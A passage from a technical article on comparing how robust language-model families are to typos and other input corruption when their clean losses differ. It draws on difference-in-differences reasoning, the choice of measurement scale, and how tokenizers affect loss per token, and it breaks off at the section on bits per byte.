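# Comparing the robustness of language model families that start from different clean losses

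## Clean loss, perturbed loss and the two questions they answer

A language model's robustness is how well its performance holds up when the input contains errors, such as typing mistakes, characters misread by a scanner, and wrong or misordered words. Researchers measure it by scoring the model on the same text before and after deliberately damaging it, then comparing the two scores. Comparing the robustness of two models is harder because they rarely do equally well on unaltered text. A difference between their scores on damaged text therefore reflects both how well each model did on the original and how much the damage worsened its score. The problem is worst between model families, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A family is a set of models from one developer line that share a design, a tokenizer and broadly the same training data.

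### From text to loss

A language model works on tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A tokenizer splits text into these tokens, and most current tokenizers use an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. As *Broken Tokens?* (2025) outlines it, the algorithm splits a large body of text into bytes, merges the most frequent pair of neighbors into a new token, and repeats. To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so a given text always yields the same tokens. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Common words tend to have their own tokens, while rarer ones are split into pieces. Tokenizers differ in where they split words. In an example from *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), one tokenizer may keep "dogs" whole and another may split it into "dog" and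 "s".

Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. To score a text, an evaluator looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the natural logarithm, averages over the T tokens and flips the sign:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The loss is the average negative log-likelihood, measured in nats per token (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and lower is better. If a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.01, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 3.00 and 4.61, and the loss is 2.42 nats per token. Nearly half of it comes from the token with probability 0.01.

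Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 11, which means the model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 11 tokens at each step. Both numbers depend on the tokenizer. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) warn against comparing perplexity directly across tokenizers, because the number of tokens in a document and the average difficulty of predicting the next token both vary. The common alternative is bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the text's length in bytes.

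### Ways of damaging a sentence

A perturbation is a deliberate change that an evaluator makes to the input, and the perturbation rate is the share of characters, words or tokens changed. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogs 68 perturbations, from doubled spaces to Cyrillic letters that look exactly like Latin ones, plus a control that returns the text unchanged.

Six common types of perturbation cover most of what matters for comparing families. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied them to 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and measured the loss of several models. The table shows how each type might change the sentence "The ice melted faster on the metal plate", alongside the losses they measured for the smallest GPT-2.

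| Perturbation | Example | GPT-2 loss at a 5% rate | GPT-2 loss at a 30% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The ice melted faster on the metal plate. | 3.92 | 3.92 |
| Random characters | The i7e melted fasQer on the metal plate. | 6.10 | 7.21 |
| Typos (neighboring keys) | The ice mekted faster on the metal plste. | 5.91 | 7.19 |
| Random token | The ice melteduity on the metal plate. | 4.81 | 8.57 |
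| Random word | The ice melted invoice on the metal plate. | 4.67 | 7.38 |
| Synonym | The ice thawed faster on the metal plate. | 4.21 | 5.43 |
| Shuffling within a window | The ice on faster the melted metal plate. | 4.37 | 6.02 |

The first row is the clean loss and the others are perturbed losses. Random characters do the most harm at 5% and random tokens do the most at 30%, partly because the character rate applies to each character and the token rate to each token. If each character has a 5% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of being changed. One wrong letter often breaks up a token. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is a single token, but the typo "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) measured the number of token edits separating the damaged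 text from the clean text, as a fraction of the clean length. At a rate of 10%, this was 0.71 for character noise and 0.11 for word noise with the GPT-2 tokenizer. The figures were 0.66 and 0.11 for Qwen2.5, and 0.69 and 0.11 for Llama.

"10% noise" can mean very different things in different studies. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the percentage to words, so 10% noise alters one character in one word out of ten. Random substitution at 10% per character would alter about four in ten five-letter words. Even the milder per-word noise can do damage. In one of the paper's examples, typos lengthened a math problem from 48 to 63 tokens, and a Llama model changed its answer from 14, which was correct, to 4.

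Chan and colleagues' formula also scores the perturbed sequence, so the model has to predict the inserted random tokens as well as the text around them. For any model, a token drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 has an average loss of at least ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats, and this minimum rises with vocabulary size. At a 30% rate, a GPT-2 that predicted every remaining token as well as before would therefore still score about 6.0. Some of the rise from 3.92 to 8.57 comes from the unpredictability of the inserted tokens, and only the remainder can reflect how the model copes with them.

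### Two questions

An evaluator who has a clean loss and a perturbed loss for each of two model families can find which family does better on corrupted text by comparing only the perturbed losses. Finding which family is more sensitive to the corruption, meaning whose loss changes more, requires all four losses.

Take two invented families:

| | Clean loss | Perturbed loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
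| Family A | 3.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Family B | 3.0 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| A minus B | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

On corrupted text A is worse by 0.3 nats. But A was already worse by 0.5 on clean text, so the corruption narrowed the gap. Subtracting the clean gap from the perturbed gap gives the baseline-adjusted difference, 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Comparing the increases gives the same number, 1.5 − 1.7 = −0.2, because the two calculations only arrange the four numbers differently:

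$$[A(p)-B(p)]-[A(0)-B(0)] = [A(p)-A(0)]-[B(p)-B(0)]$$

Here p is the perturbation rate, and 0 stands for clean text. The negative sign means that A degraded less. Family B performs better under noise even though it is more sensitive to it.

The −0.2 matters little when choosing which of the two models to deploy. If a fraction q of the incoming text is corrupted at this rate, A's average loss is 3.5 + 1.5q and B's is 3.0 + 1.7q. A's loss would be lower only if q exceeded 2.5, and q can't exceed 1, so B has the lower average loss on any mixture of clean and corrupted text. The −0.2 does matter for other claims, for example that A's tokenizer or architecture makes it less vulnerable to typos. That claim is about how much corruption raises a model's loss, and B's lower clean loss is not evidence against it.

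The answer to the second question, which model is more sensitive to corruption, depends on the scale. In perplexity, A goes from 33 to 148 and B from 20 to 110. A is still worse on corrupted text, because taking exponentials preserves the order of the losses. But A's perplexity rises by 115 and B's by 90, so A appears more sensitive, whereas B appears more sensitive in nats. Comparing sensitivity in nats assumes that the losses of equally sensitive models would rise by equal amounts in nats.

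### The same split in released models

This happens regularly in real evaluations, and with accuracy as well as loss. Zhu and colleagues measured average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks, with and without a neighboring-key typo in one word out of ten. With typos, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, using extended reasoning, fell from 0.905 to 0.758, and Mistral-7B, a much smaller open model, fell from 0.588 to 0.476. GPT-5.4 is still far ahead on the corrupted questions, but it lost more points than Mistral, 14.7 against 11.2. As a share of clean accuracy, the order reverses, with GPT-5.4 losing 16% and Mistral 19%. The 3.5-point difference between the drops could also be due to chance, because GPT-5.4 answered only 400 questions and 3.5 points is 14 of them.

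*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with GPT-5 in its minimal thinking mode, which combined high clean accuracy with the largest absolute drops. Clean scores alone may also be an unreliable way to answer the first question, since a single perturbation reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases, according to Tran's summary of the study.

Confusing the two questions can lead to doubtful advice. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested models on 500 requests to a voice assistant, with and without typos. Qwen2-7B-Instruct lost 11.7 points and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 6.9, but Qwen2 still finished ahead, at about 0.60 against 0.57, because it had started higher (0.718 against 0.642). The paper recommends Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for input with many typos because it lost only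 1.3 points, from a start of 0.624.

It finishes first of these three, at about 0.61, though its lead over Qwen2 is one point, or five requests. But a small drop alone does not make a model the best choice. Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning scored 0.694 on clean requests, so it could have lost eight points and still finished ahead. The deployer needs the perturbed accuracies, preferably from more than the single random draw of typos used in this test.

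Averages can also hide sensitivity. When Tran swapped easily confused words in 1,172 science questions ("off" for "of", for example), mean accuracy fell by less than one point, yet about fifty answers changed on each model. The drop was small because the edit turned some wrong answers right while turning right ones wrong. Two models with the same drop in accuracy may therefore differ a good deal in how many of their answers changed.

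### Why families start from different places

The usual causes of a gap in clean loss can plausibly change sensitivity too, so a simple correction for the gap may not be enough. In Chan and colleagues' comparison, Qwen2.5's clean loss is 0.592 nats lower than GPT-2's, and the two families differ in almost everything that could produce that gap. The comparison covers four GPT-2 models from 2019 and two Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with different sizes, tokenizers and training histories.

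Size is the most obvious cause. Larger models usually predict clean text better, and they may also recover better from errors. Zhu and colleagues found that typos lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on grade-school math problems by 18 points. Typos lowered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score by one point on one sample of 100 problems and by five points on another. The larger model was also released later, so size may not explain the whole difference.

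Training data can make the rise in loss larger or smaller. Barolo lists Wikipedia among the usual sources of training text, and a model that saw the test passages during training will have a low clean loss on them. Garbled copies don't match what it memorized, so its loss could rise steeply more because it has seen the clean text than because it handles typos badly. A corpus full of forum posts and chat might instead leave a model slightly worse on encyclopedic prose but much better prepared for misspellings.

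The tokenizer changes the unit of the loss and can also change sensitivity directly. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer trained on web text with many instances of "teh" is more likely to have a token for that typo than one trained on carefully edited text. A model using the first tokenizer would then receive the typo as a familiar token, while a model using the second would receive it as fragments.

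Training date matters partly because of the knowledge cutoff, the point at which data collection stopped. An older model will have a higher clean loss on a passage about recent events, and garbling the names in it may raise that loss by less. Newer models also tend to differ from older ones in size, data and tokenizer, so date is more a combination of these causes than a separate one. Altıntaş and colleagues describe the same problem for released families in general, noting that a comparison of Qwen 3 with Llama 3 cannot isolate the effect of their tokenizers because the models also differ in training data, training duration and architecture.

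Researchers have several ways to separate a model's sensitivity to perturbation from its clean score. They can subtract the gap between two models on clean text from the gap on perturbed text, as in the four-number example, or divide each model's drop by its clean score to get the relative drop. With many models, they can fit a baseline that predicts the score on corrupted text from the clean score, then measure how far each model lands above or below it. They can also plot a noise curve of the score against the perturbation rate, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on one arbitrary level of damage. In matched training, they train models that differ in a single respect, such as the tokenizer, which leaves only one candidate cause for a difference in sensitivity.

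## Theory: what subtracting the clean gap assumes

Subtracting the clean gap is the simplest of these methods. Economists use the same arithmetic, called difference-in-differences, to estimate the effects of policies, and they have worked out its assumptions in detail. Much of that work applies to language models, but one important part doesn't, because an evaluator can observe something that an economist can't.

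### Difference-in-differences

Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, describe the basic design. There are two groups and two periods. One group receives a treatment, such as a rise in the minimum wage, between the periods, and a comparison group never does. Write $\mu_{dt}$ for the average outcome of group d in period t, where d is 1 for the treated group and t is 1 for the later period. The estimator is

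$$\hat\tau = (\mu_{11}-\mu_{10})-(\mu_{01}-\mu_{00})$$

The economist wants the average effect of the treatment on the group that received it. That is the treated group's later outcome minus the outcome it would have had at that time without treatment, which nobody observes. To fill the hole, economists assume parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed equally without treatment. If $Y_t(0)$ is the untreated outcome in period t and D marks the group, then

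$$E[Y_1(0)\mid D{=}1]-E[Y_0(0)\mid D{=}1]=E[Y_1(0)\mid D{=}0]-E[Y_0(0)\mid D{=}0]$$

Economists also assume that the treatment has no effect before it starts. By the equation, the missing average is then $\mu_{10}+(\mu_{01}-\mu_{00})$, and subtracting this from $\mu_{11}$ gives the estimator.

In an example from Renson and Westreich (2025), *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?*, the share of people who are ill rises from 5% to 10% in the comparison group, and the treated group starts at 35%. Under parallel trends, the treated group would have reached 40% without treatment. If 30% of the treated group are ill after treatment, the estimated effect is a fall of 10 points. Renson and Westreich also write the estimator as one gap minus another, like the baseline-adjusted difference. In that form, the assumption is that the 30-point gap between the groups, whatever caused it, would have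 stayed at 30 points without treatment.

### Nothing is missing when the groups are models

In a comparison of two model families, clean and corrupted text take the place of the two periods, but the evaluator runs both families on both versions. If family A's loss rises by 1.5 nats and family B's by 1.7, both increases are measured, with some sampling error from the choice of passages and the random draw of typos. The evaluator doesn't have to guess what either family would have scored, so the comparison doesn't need the economists' parallel trends assumption.

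The assumption comes in when the evaluator reads a baseline-adjusted difference of −0.2 as a sign that A is less sensitive. That reading needs additivity, the assumption that equally sensitive models lose the same amount on the chosen scale whatever their clean score. Additivity can fail even for very simple damage. Suppose that a corruption replaces a share p of the tokens with random ones costing K nats each, and that both models predict the remaining tokens exactly as well as before. Each model's loss then rises by

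$$L(p)-L(0)=p\,[K-L(0)]$$

With p at 10% and K at 10.8, the loss rises by 0.73 for a model with a clean loss of 3.5 and by 0.78 for a model with a clean loss of 3.0. Neither model is more robust to the noise. The second model's loss rises more because the random tokens replace tokens that it predicted with lower loss, so the baseline-adjusted difference is −p times the clean gap.

Causal claims require more than additivity. Suppose an evaluator claims that A's tokenizer makes A less sensitive to corruption. Testing this would require comparing A with a version of A trained with B's tokenizer, which nobody has trained. Using B in its place assumes that corruption would raise the retrained model's loss as much as it raises B's, which is another form of the parallel-trends assumption.

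There are good reasons to doubt parallel trends here. In the economists' design the baseline comes before the treatment, whereas a tokenizer affects the clean loss as well as the perturbed loss. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (Renson, Dukes and Shahn, 2025) shows that, assuming causally connected variables are also correlated, parallel trends fails if the baseline outcome influences who gets the treatment. Developers create that situation when they pick a tokenizer for its clean loss. Parallel trends also fails if a hidden cause linked to the treatment affects only one of the two outcomes. A training corpus full of misspellings could be such a cause, since it may barely change loss on clean encyclopedic text but greatly change loss on text with typos.

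### Memorization, where an outcome really is missing

The classical design does suit some questions about language models. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much a model memorizes a passage as a result of training on it. The paper defines memorization as how well the model predicts the passage minus how well it would have predicted it without that training. The second quantity can't be measured directly, because no version of the model was trained without the passage.

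They worked with batches, the sets of sequences that a model trains on at one step. The treatment is training on a batch, and the comparison group is a validation set that never enters training. The outcome is log-likelihood, the summed log-probability that the model gives to a sequence. Let $\overline{Y}_c(g)$ be the average log-likelihood at checkpoint c of the batch used at step g, with ∞ standing for the validation set. Their estimate of memorization is

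$$\hat\tau_{g,c}=\left[\overline{Y}_c(g)-\overline{Y}_{g-1}(g)\right]-\left[\overline{Y}_c(\infty)-\overline{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\right]$$

Suppose a batch's average log-likelihood rises from −4,100 to −3,900 nats while the model trains on a stretch of data that includes it, and the validation average rises from −4,000 to −3,850. The model improved by 200 nats on the batch and by 150 on text it never saw, so the estimated effect of memorization is 50 nats. Comparing only the later averages would give −50, which wrongly suggests that training on the batch made the model worse at it, because the batch was harder to begin with. Lesci and colleagues point out that this simpler comparison works only if training and validation text come from the same distribution, which can fail when, for instance, developers remove duplicates from the training data but not from the validation set. Difference-in-differences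 requires only that the two averages would have changed by the same amount if the model had not trained on the batch.

The researchers applied the method to Pythia, a set of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same English text. Pythia has public checkpoints every 1,000 steps, so they grouped batches by the thousand, sampled 100 sequences from each group and added 2,000 validation sequences. Larger models memorized more and for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorization. Memorization immediately after training on a batch was stronger early in the run, when the learning rate was high. By the end of the first pass through the data, much of this memorization had faded, except for the most recent batches.

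These estimates assume that a batch would have followed the validation set's trend if the model had not been trained on it. Comparing GPT-2 with Qwen2.5 requires no such counterfactual assumption, but both studies require a choice of scale.

### The verdict depends on the scale

Renson and Westreich's example shows how much the choice of scale can matter. Illness doubled in the comparison group, from 5% to 10%. If trends are assumed equal in ratios, illness in the treated group would also have doubled without treatment, from 35% to 70%. The observed 30% then implies that the treatment cut illness by 40 points instead of 10. Renson and Westreich call parallel trends an assumption about functional form, and they see no logical reason in most applications to prefer one scale to another.

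The two invented families behave similarly. The table converts their four losses to other scales.

| Scale | Family A | Family B | A's change | B's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in nats | 3.5 → 5.0 | 3.0 → 4.7 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Perplexity | 33 → 148 | 20 → 110 | 115 | 90 |
| Cube root of perplexity | 3.21 → 5.29 | 2.72 → 4.79 | 2.08 | 2.07 |
| Average (geometric) probability per token | 0.030 → 0.007 | 0.050 → 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.041 |

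As before, B is more sensitive in nats and A is more sensitive in perplexity. B is also more sensitive in probability, and the families nearly tie on the cube root of perplexity. All four scales contain the same information, since anyone can convert between them.

The disagreement arises because each family covers a stretch of loss that the other doesn't. Both pass through the stretch from 3.5 to 4.7 nats, which adds the same amount to both changes on any scale. The comparison therefore depends on the stretch that only B covers, from 3.0 to 3.5, and the stretch that only A covers, from 4.7 to 5.0. B's stretch is larger in nats (0.5 against 0.3), but A's is larger in perplexity (38 against 13). An evaluator can't determine from the four losses which stretch should count for more.

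### When every scale agrees

Suppose A's perturbed loss had been 4.6. A's rise from 3.5 would then lie entirely within B's rise from 3.0 to 4.7, so B would have risen more on every scale.

The general rule has a short proof. Let a₀ and a₁ be A's clean and perturbed losses and b₀ and b₁ be B's, and suppose that B's interval contains A's, so that b₀ ≤ a₀ < a₁ ≤ b₁. Let g be any increasing function, applied to both families alike. Because g preserves order, g(a₁) ≤ g(b₁) and g(a₀) ≥ g(b₀). Subtracting gives

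$$g(a_1)-g(a_0)\le g(b_1)-g(b_0)$$

If g is strictly increasing and the intervals aren't identical, B's change is strictly larger.

If neither interval contains the other, each family's interval covers a range of losses that the other's does not, and an evaluator can produce either verdict by choosing a g that is steep on one of these ranges and nearly flat on the other. A verdict therefore holds on every common scale exactly when one interval contains the other. If the families have different clean losses, this requires the family with the lower clean loss to have a perturbed loss at least as high as the other's.

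The rule also works for drops in accuracy. In the test by Ganesh and colleagues, the interval for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (0.624 to about 0.61) lies inside the one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.642 to about 0.57), so Qwen2.5 lost less whether the evaluator uses points, percentages or log-odds. The intervals for GPT-5.4 and Mistral-7B, whose order reversed between points and percentages, do not overlap.

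The choice of scale matters much less when clean scores are nearly equal. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 had a clean accuracy of 0.908 in standard mode and 0.905 with extended reasoning, and typos lowered accuracy more in the reasoning mode. The clean scores differ by about one question in 400, so a scale would have to be very steep around 0.9 to change the conclusion that typos hurt the reasoning mode more.

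In Chan and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, replacing 5% of tokens shrank the gap between GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 only from 0.592 nats on clean text to 0.438. The gap kept its sign, so the adjusted difference of −0.154 could change sign on another scale.

The proof requires both families' losses to be on the same scale, and nats per token are not comparable when the tokenizers differ. It also requires applying g to the final averages rather than to each passage before averaging. For two passages with losses of 2 and 6 nats, the average loss is 4 and the corresponding perplexity is 55, but the average of the two passages' perplexities is 205. In economics, *Identification of Child Penalties* (2026) treats parallel trends in logs and in logs of averages as separate assumptions for the same reason.

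### What economists have proved about scale

Roth and Sant'Anna proved that, when the conversion is applied to individual outcomes, parallel trends holds on every scale if and only if the cumulative distributions of the untreated outcomes move in parallel. This means that for every value y, the share of untreated outcomes at or below y must change by the same amount in both groups.

They then showed which distributions can satisfy this. Each one has to be a mixture of two parts:

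$$F_{dt}(y)=\theta\,G_t(y)+(1-\theta)\,H_d(y)$$

G may change over time but is the same for both groups, while H may differ between groups but does not change over time. The weight on G is θ, which is between 0 and 1. If θ is 1, the groups have identical distributions in each period, as they would if treatment had been assigned at random. If θ is 0, neither group's distribution would have changed without the treatment.

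In the intermediate case, part of each group looks randomly assigned and the rest stays constant. Roth and Sant'Anna give an example in which half the people are younger workers, whose earnings grow but don't depend on the group, and half are older workers, whose earnings depend on the group but don't grow. Average earnings start at 22.65 in one group and 51.10 in the other, and rise by 10.47 in both. Average log earnings rise by 0.50 in both.

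The theorem concerns four distributions, so an evaluator can apply it to passage losses by replacing groups with model families, and periods with clean and corrupted text. Two families can be equally sensitive on every scale only if they have identical loss distributions, the corruption has no effect, or the whole clean gap comes from passages that the corruption leaves untouched. In the first case there is no clean gap to correct for, and the third is hard to believe when every passage contains typos. So if two families with a real clean gap are equally sensitive in nats, they will almost certainly be unequally sensitive on some other scale.

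The theorem also gives a test of whether two families could be equally sensitive on all scales. Suppose that 20% of B's passages have a clean loss below 2.5 nats and 2% do after corruption, a fall of 18 points. If 10% of A's passages started below 2.5, an equal fall would leave A with −8% of its passages there, which is impossible, so A and B cannot be equally sensitive on all scales. Roth and Sant'Anna ran the equivalent test on US wages, comparing states that raised their minimum wage with states that didn't. Between 2007 and 2015 the implied share of workers earning about $5 to $7 an hour was negative, and they rejected parallel trends on all scales (p < 0.001). For 2010 to 2015 they could not reject it (p = 0.29), but that does not show that it holds.

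Accuracy comparisons still depend on the choice of scale, even though each answer is either right or wrong. Converting the 0s and 1s for individual answers to two other numbers can't disturb parallel trends. But log-odds and relative drops convert the average accuracy of a whole test, and the theorem doesn't cover such conversions.

Athey and Imbens (2006), in *Identification and Inference in Nonlinear Difference-in-Differences Models*, replaced additivity with an assumption that doesn't depend on the outcome's scale, in a method they call changes-in-changes. The standard model treats an outcome as the sum of a group effect, a period effect and random variation. Changes-in-changes treats it as an increasing function of a hidden characteristic. That function can change between periods but must be the same for both groups. In an example from their 2002 working paper, the outcome is a wage and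 the hidden characteristic is ability. The return to ability can grow over time, and one group can have abler workers than the other.

An evaluator could adapt the method by matching percentiles. Suppose A's clean loss on a passage is 3.5, and 70% of B's clean losses lie below 3.5. If 70% of B's perturbed losses lie below 5.3, then A's perturbed loss on the passage should be about 5.3, assuming A responds to corruption as B does. Repeating this for all of A's passages gives a predicted distribution to compare with A's actual perturbed losses. Converting the losses to another scale with an increasing function doesn't change the percentages, so the method gives the same prediction on any such scale.

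Changes-in-changes is still a strong assumption when the groups are model families. A passage with a loss of 3.5 may be ordinary for A and unusually hard for B, and typos may affect a hard passage full of rare names differently from an ordinary one. The method also gives no prediction for passages on which A's clean loss is higher than any of B's. The prediction does not depend on the scale used to measure loss, but the average gap between prediction and result may, if A did better than predicted on some parts of the distribution and worse on others.

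### Removable interactions and spurious deficits

Psychologists ran into the same problem in studies of memory. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment in which people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions. Recall is better in the first condition at both delays and falls faster in the second. Whether people also lose information faster in the second condition depends on how recall probability relates to the amount of information remaining in memory. Loftus drew four increasing curves that could relate the two. Under two of them, the second condition loses more information. Under another the losses are equal, and under the last the first condition loses more.

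Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Loftus concluded that if researchers know only that the curve is increasing, they can interpret an interaction only when it crosses over, meaning that the order of the conditions flips. This happens when the family that is better on clean text is worse on corrupted text, which is the same case as containment. *Buy three but get only two* gives another version of the rule, that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two design is always uninterpretable. For the invented families, the average effect of corruption is 1.6 nats, the average gap between families is 0.4, and the interaction, half of the baseline-adjusted difference, is 0.1 in size. The interaction can exceed the family gap only if the clean and perturbed gaps have opposite signs.

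Loftus showed that more interactions become interpretable if the curve is known to flatten as it rises. B is more sensitive than A on any scale that flattens as loss rises, because such a scale gives each nat in the low stretch, from 3.0 to 3.5, at least as much weight as each nat in the high one. Only a scale that steepens somewhere, as perplexity does, can reverse this conclusion.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction "removable" if an increasing transformation of the measurement scale can eliminate it. For example, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h and from 60 to 70 km/h are equal gains in speed, but on a 100 km trip the first saves 30 minutes and the second about 14. When they showed made-up results to 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, only four recognized the removable interaction. They also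 checked 66 significant two-by-two interactions from the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and classed only four as clearly impossible to remove.

Their discussion of floors applies directly to accuracy. After a long enough delay, everyone's recall approaches zero, so people who started higher must lose more, whatever their rate of forgetting. Accuracy under heavy corruption similarly approaches a floor, the accuracy of guessing. On four-option questions, models that start at 90% and 60% will both end near 25%, dropping 65 and 35 points, so testing only at that noise level will make the better model look more fragile.

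*Problems in the measurement of cognitive deficit* (Chapman and Chapman, 1973) identified a related artifact in schizophrenia research. Patients did worse than other people on almost every task, and many studies asked which tasks they did especially badly on, but the answer often reflected properties of the tasks. A later commentary, *This Week's Citation Classic* (Chapman and Chapman, 1984), explains that a group that is weaker overall falls furthest behind on tasks with high reliability and a wide spread of scores, which tend to be tasks of middling difficulty. A general deficit can therefore look like a specific one. *Demonstrating specific cognitive deficits* (Strauss, 2001) restates the point as a requirement that the tasks separate strong from weak performers equally well.

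Clean and corrupted versions of a benchmark are two such tasks. In the example below, two models are always one unit apart in log-odds, the logarithm of accuracy divided by one minus accuracy, and a corruption lowers both by two units. The accuracies are invented and are for questions without answer options.

| Benchmark | Stronger model | Weaker model | Larger drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 → 0.72 | 0.87 → 0.49 | Weaker |
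| Hard | 0.60 → 0.17 | 0.36 → 0.07 | Stronger |

The weaker model looks more fragile on the easy benchmark and the stronger one looks more fragile on the hard one, although the models and the damage in log-odds are the same. This happens because a given change in log-odds changes accuracy most near 50% and little near 0% or 100%. Chapman and Chapman recommended matching tasks on difficulty, reliability and spread, using only normal subjects to set the match. In model evaluation, that might mean choosing harder clean questions until a reference set of models scores the same on them as on the corrupted ones.

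Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest matching the groups instead, for example by varying people's study time so that everyone starts at the same level of recall. With language models, an evaluator could match the clean losses by using an earlier training checkpoint of the stronger family, or a smaller model from it. Two intervals with the same starting point always satisfy containment, so the verdict no longer depends on the scale. But a smaller or half-trained model may not respond to typos as the full one does.

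### Choosing a scale by its purpose

Wagenmakers and colleagues considered the objection that some scales are better than others, but doubted that a single proper scale exists. They do accept interactions that researchers interpret at the level of the observed data. For example, they agreed with a reviewer that it's useful to know that older people forget more of what they learned over a week. By the same reasoning, "typos add 1.5 nats to A's loss and 1.7 to B's" is an acceptable finding, but it doesn't by itself support a claim about how well each model copes with typos in general.

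For a finding at the observed level, the evaluator should choose a scale on which the damage from corruption adds up for the purpose at hand. Loss in nats suits compression, because a model's total loss on a text, converted to bits, is the length of the file that an ideal compressor built on that model would produce. If both invented families split a text into the same 1,000 tokens, corruption makes A's file about 270 bytes longer and B's about 307 bytes longer. Extra nats add up across tokens and documents, but extra perplexity does not. For a service that answers questions, accuracy points are the better scale because the damage is the number of wrong answers.

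The way a corruption works can also make nats the right scale. Suppose a corruption inserts random tokens instead of replacing existing ones, and both models still predict the original tokens as well as before. If each inserted token adds the same loss for both models, the total loss per original token rises equally for both, whatever their clean losses, and additivity holds exactly. Additivity in nats also holds whenever corruption divides the per-token probability of the text by the same factor for every equally sensitive model. Roth and Sant'Anna make room for this kind of argument when they say that researchers can use knowledge of the context to defend one functional form. They give the example of a standard production function in economics, which may imply parallel trends in logs but not in levels.

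The four losses from one pair of models can't show whether real typos behave this way. *Estimating treatment effects with a unified semi-parametric difference-in-differences approach* (2025) makes the corresponding point about policy studies. With two groups and two periods, researchers can't directly test parallel trends on any scale, but with several earlier periods they can check whether the assumption is plausible. For language models, the extra evidence would have to come from more models. If several sizes of one family have quite different clean losses and typos raise them all by about the same number of nats, then additivity in nats is plausible for typos in that family. If the rise shrinks steadily as clean loss grows, plain subtraction will make weaker families look more robust than they are.

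## Theory: how tokenizers change the unit of loss

When two families use different tokenizers, a nat per token is not the same quantity for both, because the loss is averaged over tokens and each tokenizer splits the same text into a different number of them. The comparisons so far have ignored this. Subtracting the gap in clean loss doesn't correct for it, because corruption also changes the number of tokens, by more for some tokenizers than for others.

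### Two models with identical predictions

Suppose two models differ only in their tokenizers and assign the same probability to a 1,000-byte passage, so each has a total loss of 800 nats. (An ordinary English letter takes one byte in UTF-8, the standard text encoding.) An evaluator then replaces some of the letters with random ones, and each model's total loss rises to 1,600 nats.

| | Tokens | Nats per token | Change | Nats per byte | Change |
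|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 → 400 | 3.2 → 4.0 | +0.8 | 0.8 → 1.6 | +0.8 |
| Model B | 200 → 400 | 4.0 → 4.0 | 0 | 0.8 → 1.6 | +0.8 |

A and B make the same predictions on both versions of the passage, so neither can be more sensitive to corruption than the other. In nats per token, however, corruption raises A's loss from 3.2 to 4.0 and leaves B's at 4.0, so the baseline-adjusted difference is +0.8 and A appears to be more sensitive. By the containment rule, A also seems more sensitive on every scale, since B's interval lies inside A's. But the rule applies only when both families' losses are on one scale, and these losses are not.

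The algebra shows where the subtraction goes wrong. Let ℓ(p) be the loss in nats per byte, which is the same for both models, and let m(p) be a tokenizer's average number of bytes per token. The gap in nats per token is then

$$A(p)-B(p)=\ell(p)\,[m_A(p)-m_B(p)]$$

On clean text, A has 4 bytes per token and B has 5, so the gap is 0.8 × (4 − 5) = −0.8. On corrupted text, both have 2.5 bytes per token, so the gap is zero. Subtracting the clean gap would remove the tokenizers' contribution only if that contribution were the same on clean and corrupted text.

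Subtracting clean loss from corrupted loss would mislead here even if the corruption left the token counts unchanged. With 250 tokens for A and 200 for B throughout, A's loss would rise from 3.2 to 6.4 and B's from 4.0 to 8.0, so B would appear more sensitive by 0.8 nats. Dividing each increase by the clean loss would fix that case, since both losses double, but not the original example, where the relative increases are 25% and zero.

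Real tokenizers differ this much on clean text. *The Languini Kitchen* (Stanić, Ashley and colleagues, 2023) trained tokenizers of different sizes on a large collection of books and found averages from 2.84 bytes per token with a vocabulary of 2,048 to 4.25 with a vocabulary of 131,072. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) found that token counts vary significantly with the kind of text as well as with the model, so they may also change on text full of typos.

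The distortion between any two released families may be smaller than in the example. Character noise at a 10% rate caused nearly as many token edits relative to the clean length with Qwen2.5's tokenizer as with GPT-2's. This suggests that the two tokenizers break up damaged words to a similar degree.

### Bits per byte

The simplest remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text. If L is the total loss in nats, N the number of tokens and B the number of bytes, then

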